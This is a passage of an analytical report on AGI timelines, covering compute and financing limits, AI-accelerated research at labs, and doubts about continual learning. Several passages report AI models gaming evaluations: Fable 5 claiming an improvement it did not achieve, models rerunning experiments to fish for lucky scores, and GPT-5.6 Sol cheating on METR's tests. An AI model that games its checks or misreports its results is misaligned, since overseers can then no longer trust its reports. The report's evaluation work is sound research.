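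The table extends Todd's figures. It assumes that training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, roughly its recent pace, and that a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, the rate Epoch AI has measured. Each tenfold increase in compute then takes 20 months and costs about five times as much as the one before.

| Training compute, relative to GPT-4 | Date | Cost of the final run | Cost of the cluster |
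|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | Mid-2028 | $6 billion | $60 billion |
| 10,000 times | Early 2030 | $31 billion | $310 billion |
| 100,000 times | Late 2031 | $160 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 1 million times | Mid-2033 | $820 billion | $8.2 trillion |

The companies can probably manage one more tenfold increase after 2028. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts expect the large cloud companies (hyperscalers) to invest about $1.2 trillion in 2030, so a $310 billion cluster would take about a quarter of that year's budget. The $1.6 trillion cluster would cost more than the whole budget. The last cluster would cost more than the roughly $5.4 trillion analysts expect these companies to invest from 2026 to 2030.

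A cluster lasts for years and does other work between training runs, so no single model has to earn back the cluster's full price. But the training run alone would cost $160 billion in late 2031, and the leading AI developers together now earn about $100 billion a year.

If spending stopped growing, the same budget would still buy 49% more compute each year. A tenfold increase would then take almost six years, and by the same arithmetic the 10,000-times model would arrive in 2034 instead of early 2030.

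### Chips and memory

Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip, to 2.5-fold now, according to Epoch AI. Growth in the most recent quarters looks slower still, but the difference is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips. Sales of Google's own chips are accelerating. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped Google chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

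TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, used to fill its most advanced factories mainly with phone processors. Part of the growth in AI chips came from taking over that capacity. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now use about half of the capacity of these factories. Once they use all of it, their output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. New factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

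Todd thinks that even with ASML working at full capacity, world chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow about 1.6-fold a year. Halving growth to this rate in Kwa's simplified forecast moved the end of the forecast from 2032 to between 2033 and 2037.

By a rough calculation, AI chips would use up the reserve, filling all of TSMC's advanced capacity, by about spring 2028. This assumes that the total computing power of new AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, performance per chip rises 30% a year, and TSMC expands its advanced capacity by 20% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in the leading clusters had improved 1.6-fold a year, which would move the date to mid-2029. The later date is probably optimistic, because chip designers achieved some of that improvement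 by putting more silicon into each chip.

Memory may run short sooner. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory stacked beside them, and the market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity, so AI can double its share only once, as with TSMC's factories. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies found supply tight in May, with only three major manufacturers left, all able to raise prices. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the memory shortage to be worse than any shortage of processors or power, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him. The summary is a weak source, but Jefferies' analysis is consistent with it.

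The leading labs can grow their compute faster than the chip industry grows its output for a few years by taking a larger share of that output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled. If the two companies started with 20% and both rates continued, with OpenAI's rate applying to their combined compute, they would have about 80% within five years.

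More recent data suggest they have less time. The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. At that rate the two labs would reach 80% in early 2029, three years after the starting point. But they would have to slow down earlier, because Google, Meta and the Chinese developers will not give up their chips. After that, for a lab to keep growing fourfold a year, world spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

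### Data centres and electricity

The largest AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 946 megawatts for its computing hardware. By November, the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

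The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images and permits. At that rate, the largest site would have about 3,800 megawatts in May 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts. Plans for 2028 imply a doubling time of nearly 17 months.

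This slowdown could disappear as companies announce more sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a site that opens in late 2028 may not have been announced yet. But computing power, which matters more for training, shows the same slowdown. The computing power of the largest site doubled every seven months up to mid-2026, and Epoch AI's list of planned sites implies a doubling about every ten months from then until the start of 2028.

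Forecasts for 2030 put power needs at several times what any site has now. Extending the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Epoch AI projected that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI later forecast with EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, that one leading training run would need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. Starting from Fairwater's 2.3 gigawatts in May 2028, a single site would reach 4 gigawatts in mid-2029 even at the slower doubling time. It would reach 9 gigawatts in early 2030 if the ten-month doubling returned, or in early 2031 at the slower rate.

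The United States as a whole can probably supply the power. EPRI and Epoch AI expect US power capacity for AI to rise from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. Patel says the country could add about 20 gigawatts a year with gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and a better grid, so 45 more gigawatts would take a little over two years to build. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running AI, and 80,000 Hours argues that data centres could pay two or three times the usual price for it.

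However, that forecast already assumes slower growth. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its compute quadrupled, so each watt provided about a third more compute every year. If US compute grew 2.5-fold a year with the same gain in efficiency, AI would need roughly 120 gigawatts by 2030, about a tenth of the country's present generating capacity. Even at Patel's rate, builders would fall slightly short of that. Power would become a serious limit around 2030, but only if chip production had not slowed by then.

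### Who pays

The cloud companies invested $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and Vanguard's figure for 2026 is $777 billion. The Next Web (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that this investment was growing about 70% a year while cash from the companies' operations was growing about 23%, so investment would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

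The companies have borrowed the difference. ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* reports that AI companies worldwide had issued about $450 billion of debt by early September, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. JP Morgan's analysts expect debt to pay for about $4.1 trillion of AI investment between 2026 and 2030.

The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of 26 November called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* puts the hyperscalers' bond issues for the year at more than $300 billion. Their total exposure is far larger and, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), includes promises such as leases and guarantees, which do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. Some of the financing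 is circular because a supplier guarantees a customer's loans, and the customer then buys the supplier's products. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both a buyer and the money it guaranteed.

Market confidence can change quickly. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value in one November week, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Nvidia led the fall, and hedge funds made it worse by cutting their borrowing. Prices then partly recovered. Reuters put the drop in the main share indices over three months at only 4% to 6%, with little effect on other markets. Even so, some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had become choosier about data-centre loans.

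Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion that investors lent for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it before the company's revenue took off. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the loans for chips, and Google guaranteed rents on the buildings. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without a guarantee at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed loan, which is also repaid first.

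Epoch AI concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. That was before the November fall, and the deals depended on Broadcom and Google being willing to take on risk. Executives at smaller cloud companies told The Information that capital is more of a bottleneck than chips. Both views may be right, since a company without a rich supplier behind it has to persuade lenders on its own.

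Whether the lending continues depends on revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading AI developers' revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Their revenue would have to grow twelvefold, from $100 billion to $1.2 trillion a year, to match what the cloud companies expect to invest. That would happen by spring 2028 at the 2026 rate, by early 2029 if revenue triples each year, and by spring 2030 if it only doubles. The revenue needed could be lower, because some of the investment serves other business, or higher, because revenue also has to cover staff, electricity and interest.

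Revenue also depends on chips. In April 2026 Anthropic could not serve all its paying customers, who ran into usage limits and outages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that every new customer adds to the compute a lab has to buy. A developer can raise prices or make its models cheaper to run, but its sales cannot grow much faster than its capacity for long.

### Getting more from the same chips

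Capacity to run AI is growing faster than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Revenue grew 5.5-fold, so it outpaced capacity by much less than it outpaced computing power. The price of renting a chip by the hour has still risen about 30% in 2026.

Better methods have also reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. If that continued while the stock of chips grew only 1.7-fold a year, developers could still run about five times as many copies of an AI of fixed ability each year as the year before. Epoch AI expects a shortage of capacity to run AI soon, but also expects small models to match today's best ones quickly. Once an AI is good enough to do research or office work, a chip shortage would therefore delay its spread less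 than chip growth alone would imply.

Training a better AI is harder to protect from a slowdown in compute growth. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year when training compute grows fourfold, but a little under fivefold when training compute grows 1.6-fold. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, because there would be too few chips to test them on. Todd expects that progress which now takes two years would take three to five if compute growth alone slowed, and five to seven if hiring slowed as well.

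### Which limit comes first

Rising chip rental prices suggest that buyers are already competing for too few machines, so physical supply rather than money is the limit today. If AI revenue at least triples each year, supply will probably stay the main limit. Memory is most likely to hold up growth in 2027, followed by TSMC's advanced factories in 2028 or 2029.

Money could become the limit sooner, in 2027, if revenue disappoints or lenders pull back. Analysts expect the cloud companies' investment to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion from 2027. With compute per dollar improving 49% a year, level spending would buy about 1.5 times as much compute each year, nearly the same growth as Todd estimates if ASML limits chip production. But analysts have underestimated this investment before. They raised their 2026 forecast from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

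Neither limit would stop AI progress suddenly, because chips that companies have already bought keep working. The table compares the world's stock of AI compute if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year with the stock if sales growth slows to 1.56-fold a year from 2029. It does not subtract chips that wear out, and it sets the stock at the end of 2028 to 1.

| End of year | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold | Sales grow 1.56-fold from 2029 |
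|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 | 1 |
| 2029 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2030 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 2031 | 16 | 5.7 |
| 2032 | 39 | 9.2 |

The stock still almost doubles in 2029, so a forecast of AGI in that year hardly depends on whether the slowdown happens. By the end of 2032, the stock is less than a quarter of its trend level, about a year and a half behind. These limits therefore matter much more for a forecast of AGI in 2033 or 2034 that extends today's compute growth than for one in 2029.

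Todd's odds are less sharply split than "by 2030 or much later" suggests. Assuming no major pause, he gives 40% to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. In the forecasts he cites for it, an Automated Coder arrives between 2027 and 2030, and AI better than experts at almost all cognitive work follows one to three years later, so even the fast scenario could take until 2033. He gives 30% to a medium scenario, in which progress slows around 2029 but AI is close enough by then to have transformative effects before 2036. The last 30% covers everything else, including decades of useful but limited AI. He says any of these figures could change by 25 points depending on the day.

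## Is AI speeding up its own development enough to bring the date forward?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, and at Anthropic it may have helped double the pace of progress. If the pace stayed at double, Kwa's simple model would still put AGI around 2030 or 2031. For AGI to arrive before 2029, AI's help would have to keep growing quickly through 2027.

### Amdahl's law

Researchers use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so they reach the next model sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives even sooner. How much time each round saves depends on the work AI can't yet do.

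Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for coding and five for choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks. If AI does the coding instantly, it takes five. Automating half the work can therefore at most double the pace. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Kwa's formula for uplift, 1/(1 − *f*), expresses it, where *f* is the share of work automated. Each halving of the remaining human work doubles the pace again, so going from 50% to 75% automation speeds up the project by the same factor as going from none to 50%.

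Nobody has measured *f*, the automated share, well, partly because it is based on how people used to spend their time, and fewer of them still work the old way. Epoch AI has made a start by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far today's AI automates each one, though the ratings are Epoch's own judgement. Most of the evidence is about uplift instead.

### Trials with programmers

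According to an IBM article, METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 16 programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

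In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The programmers supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, making them 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR thinks these figures are too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

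The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to estimate how including the missing tasks and programmers would have changed the result. Even with values chosen to favour AI, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%. This is some evidence that AI sped up open-source programmers only modestly in late 2025, but the data don't include the most enthusiastic users, and the models have improved a great deal since.

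In November, METR ran a pilot in which everyone used AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a gain over an older model, so the gain over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. But the pilot used a single task, which suited AI unusually well because a script's running time is easy to measure.

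### What staff report and how much code they write

Figures from inside Anthropic are far higher and have risen fast. In late 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers reported an average boost of 50%, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. In an April 2026 survey, the figure was about fourfold. By October, users of the best internal model put it at about twelvefold in informal polls. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

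METR regards the October polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, about Opus 4.6, for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Sixteen people answered that survey, with estimates from 30% to 700%.

Respondents may also mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed. An employee who does one kind of task four times as fast might also report being four times as productive, although the company gains much less. METR (2026) therefore asks separately about speed and about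 the value of what people produce. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take has sped up tenfold, but most of the extra charts may be worth little.

Programmers in METR's first trial worked at 0.84 times their normal speed but thought they had worked at 1.2 times, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated to the same degree in April, the fourfold uplift they reported was actually 2.8-fold. This correction is rough because the people and tools were different.

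Measuring productivity by counting code avoids relying on people's opinions but has its own distortions. Anthropic called its eightfold figure for merged code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. AI-written code can also pass automated tests and still be poor. METR's *Notes* describes an experiment in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

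Kwa argues that the eightfold figure still implies an uplift above 2 under every standard economic formula, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If extra code can't replace any other part of the job, a researcher who no longer spends time coding can spend twice as long on everything else, for an uplift of 2. If code can replace everything else, the researcher does nothing but code and the uplift is 4. Kwa's estimate is about 2.5. The assumption about time matters more than the choice of formula. If coding used to take only a quarter of the time, the Cobb-Douglas formula would give an uplift of 1.7.

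OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If both losses reduce research output equally, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives labour a weight of about 0.4 and compute 0.6, and implies that the agents raise a team's output by only about 23%. These answers are also opinions, and three months gives a team little time to reorganise around its agents, but researchers know this trade-off well.

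### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, because part of that progress comes from buying chips. The table shows how much faster effective compute would grow at each uplift, based on Kwa's yearly growth rates (2.6-fold for compute and 5-fold for methods) and a weight of 0.4 for labour. The calculation leaves out the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, which would lower the figures over time.

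| Uplift | Where the figure comes from | Speed of improvement in methods | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Returning programmers in METR's second trial | 1.1 times normal | 1.05 times normal |
| 2.5 | Kwa, July 2026 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |

METR's investigation at Anthropic estimated the last column directly from the company's index of benchmark scores. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) The estimate was 1.7 before METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

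Only the twelvefold uplift in the table would double the pace, and METR hardly believes that figure. Either the staff are closer to the truth than METR thinks, or something besides AI's help pushed the scores up. METR leaves room for the second explanation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also believes that other causes played a large role in late 2025, though it attributes most of today's speed-up to AI. One possible cause is training models to reason at length before answering, which Epoch AI identified in April as the driver of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined. Another, Tadepalli argues, is that Anthropic was buying more compute for experiments.

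Anthropic may also have been playing down how much AI was speeding up its work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

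A speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times at the leading company fits all of this evidence reasonably well. AI was still mainly assisting people there, and whether it speeds up its own development further depends on how soon it can do research without them.

### Tests of whole research projects

Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent something as useful as SDPO, a recent human-invented training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen SDPO, 3,000 hours of chip time each to improve on an older method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but only 15% at equal training time because it made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though its write-up claimed one.

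Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5's notes described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models whose training data probably covered SDPO did better but still fell short of the original result, so carrying out a good idea was also difficult. The test covered one technique and two main attempts. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

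Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in July with a different test. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the original researchers grade the answers. The agents, built mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to chips, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers without help. The graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both, citing badly chosen experiments and unsupported conclusions.

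The agents could not tell when to abandon an idea. When they reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but they mostly carried on anyway and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. Neither agent spent half its budget, and one stopped seven hours early. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this performance with the progress agents now make on many benchmarks because success there is easy to verify.

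Models' research judgement also looks weak when tested on its own. In August, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, which asks models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

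AI agents do research much better when they can measure success. In another August study, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten known faults in small open models, such as deception and flattery, each measured by its own score. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Success rates for OpenAI's agents vary similarly by task. Working on their own, they succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

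Under Amdahl's law, the areas where AI is weak limit the total speedup. If choosing experiments and judging results take a fifth of researchers' time and AI can't help with them, uplift can't exceed 5, however good AI becomes at everything else. By the same calculation as in the table above, overall progress would then go at most about 1.6 times as fast as normal. Researchers also have to check AI results they can't trust, and that time counts as unautomated work. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any other public model. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted it as success.

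### Do chips cap the loop?

Even a lab with unlimited AI researchers would have a limited number of chips for experiments. Some forecasters think this limit would soon stop AI development from accelerating. Others think faster researchers would adapt, for example by finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping failing runs early and giving more chips to whoever uses them best.

The disagreement is about the parameter for how easily labour can replace compute, which is 0 in Kwa's model. At any value below 0, adding labour can't raise research speed past a certain limit. The table shows how fast methods improve when the number of chips stays fixed and labour's weight is 0.4.

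| Substitution number | Uplift of 10 | Uplift of 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | No ceiling |
| −0.15 (AI Futures Model's median) | 2.3 times | 4.4 times | 30 times |
| −0.5 | 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
| −1 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

The rows are fairly close up to an uplift of 10, and no lab has ever had a hundred times as much research labour for the same chips, so the evidence so far can't settle the dispute. If the number is −0.5 or lower, most of the gain has already come by an uplift of 10, and the loop can't produce an explosion. With the AI Futures Model's −0.15, chips hardly matter until AI does nearly all the work.

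METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that a shortage of chips for experiments, data or new ideas would hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so outsiders can't check it. The whole-project tests suggest that today's agents are limited by poor judgement before they are limited by resources, since Kirgis's agents left more than half of their money unspent. Chips may become the limit only after their judgement improves.

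### What it would take to reach AGI before 2029

In the worked version of Kwa's model, AI research reaches 99% automation at the start of 2032, five years of normal progress after January 2027. If Anthropic has progressed at twice the normal speed for a year, it is about a year ahead of that schedule and has four years of normal progress left. The table divides those four to five years by various speeds, then adds either one year or Greenblatt's 1.75 years for the step from automated AI research to AGI.

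| Average speed from January 2027 | AI research 99% automated | AGI, if one year later | AGI, if 1.75 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times normal | 2030 | 2031 | Late 2031 to mid-2032 |
| 2 times | Early to mid-2029 | Early to mid-2030 | Late 2030 to spring 2031 |
| 3 times | May to September 2028 | May to September 2029 | Early to mid-2030 |
| 5 times | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | Mid- to late 2029 |

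Any speed-up in METR's plausible range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, therefore puts AGI between 2029 and 2032 if it stays constant. AGI would arrive before 2029 only if progress averaged between four and five times the normal pace from January 2027 and the step to AGI took no more than about a year. Greenblatt does expect a shorter step if AI research is automated early.

Since chips arrive no faster, methods would have to improve six to seven times as fast as normal. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, that requires an average uplift of about 25 to 40 times if labour has a weight of 0.55, the value Greenblatt uses, and 80 to 150 times if its weight is 0.4. If chips are harder to replace with labour than the formula assumes, the target may be impossible to reach.

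How likely this is depends mostly on today's uplift. If today's uplift is 12 and the gain doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated for coding, the uplift averages about 30 during 2027. Progress is then 4.4 times as fast as normal at Greenblatt's weight, which is just enough, and 2.8 times as fast at the lower weight. If today's uplift is 2.5 and the gain grows at the same rate, the uplift averages about 5 and progress is only 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast as normal.

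A weaker loop would be enough if automation follows ability more closely than Kwa's middle setting implies. With 1/*v* at 1.5, the bottom of his range, AI research would be 99% automated after only one to two more years of progress at the normal pace. At double that pace, it would get there between mid-2027 and the start of 2028, and AGI could follow during 2028. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Both dates require AI to exercise judgement that it lacked in the 2026 tests.

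## Do today's methods lack something that would push AGI past 2034?

Today's methods may lack something that would delay AGI past 2034, most likely the ability to learn on the job. Forecasts of AGI in the early 2030s assume that developers can get there by extending known methods. Andrej Karpathy, Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun and others doubt this because they think today's models lack abilities that more computing power alone won't supply. If they are right, AGI requires new ideas, and past trends can't be used to predict when anyone will have them.

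Many researchers shared this doubt in 2025. In March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 AI researchers. According to Voss, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI.

That answer implies no particular date, since a researcher can believe that scaling alone won't be enough and still expect AGI by 2032 if new methods keep arriving. In Kwa's model, which gives 2032 for the automation of AI research, better methods already account for nearly two thirds of the growth in effective compute. It is harder to say whether AI needs a different kind of improvement from the ones researchers have been making.

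### Learning on the job

A language model stores information in its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour, and in a temporary working memory, which holds the text it processes during a conversation. Karpathy, who worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that the weights hold only a "hazy recollection" of the training text, while the model can directly access everything in its working memory.

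Patel estimated how much information one version of Meta's Llama 3 stores per token (a word or part of a word). The weights store about 0.07 bits for each token the model reads in training. Working memory takes up about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. But only the weights remain after a conversation ends, and developers normally stop changing them once they release the model.

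Patel (2025) came to see this as the main obstacle after spending over a hundred hours trying to use models for his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs during a session, its suggestions improved, but the next session kept none of that improvement. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. He argues that such notes lose too much detail. In his experience, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement after condensing its memory into a summary, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

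The weakness matters because most jobs depend on knowledge that exists only in one workplace. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) recounts a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training programme for one laboratory's slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task, when a human assistant can learn both from a few remarks.

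He also sees a contradiction in the companies paying for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. If models will soon learn such things by themselves, he thinks the spending is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He accepts the counterargument that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, but only for skills like using a browser, not for learning the habits of a particular firm.

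In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. By December he expected a first, weak version of this ability in 2026 and the human level perhaps five to ten years later, roughly 2031 to 2036. He expected AGI, meaning AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two.

One of the *AI 2027* writers answered the June essay by giving the same ability a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected superhuman coders to speed up research so much that an advance which feels like it belongs in 2032 would come a few months after the coders. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers retrain the model on its recent work every week, then every day, and later find a more elegant method, without any single breakthrough.

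Greenblatt replied that people probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks both gaps are matters of degree and are shrinking. He also guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it learned on the job as efficiently as the best people do. Patel found that order very implausible. Researchers have looked for the recipe for general intelligence for most of a century, and he doubted that an AI without a child's ability to learn would find it.

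The evidence from 2026 is thin. Readers of Astral Codex Ten still disagreed about whether the obstacle is technical. One thought that companies had no economic reason to build continual learners while scaling still worked, and another that a model first trained to imitate text can never become one. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), might soon release a model rumoured to update its weights while it reads. Singh's October overview of such companies, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, mentions no release.

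GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when its reasoning was preserved between requests, so most of its failures without this came from forgetting rather than from an inability to work out new rules. But the puzzles are short, and the result doesn't show that notes would be enough after six months with the same employer, when there is far more to remember and much of it is hard to put into words.

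### Learning from little data

Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, about a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' excellent test scores.

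He explained it by comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other also does well after only 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models resemble the first student because their developers collect every available problem, generate more, and train on all of them. Developers also tend to choose training tasks that resemble the tests, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

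In a late 2025 interview, Sutskever predicted that the current approach will "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away (late 2030 to 2045). He thinks people have a better method of learning than today's AI, and that machines could have it too. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and walk from so little experience, but he doesn't think it explains how they learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

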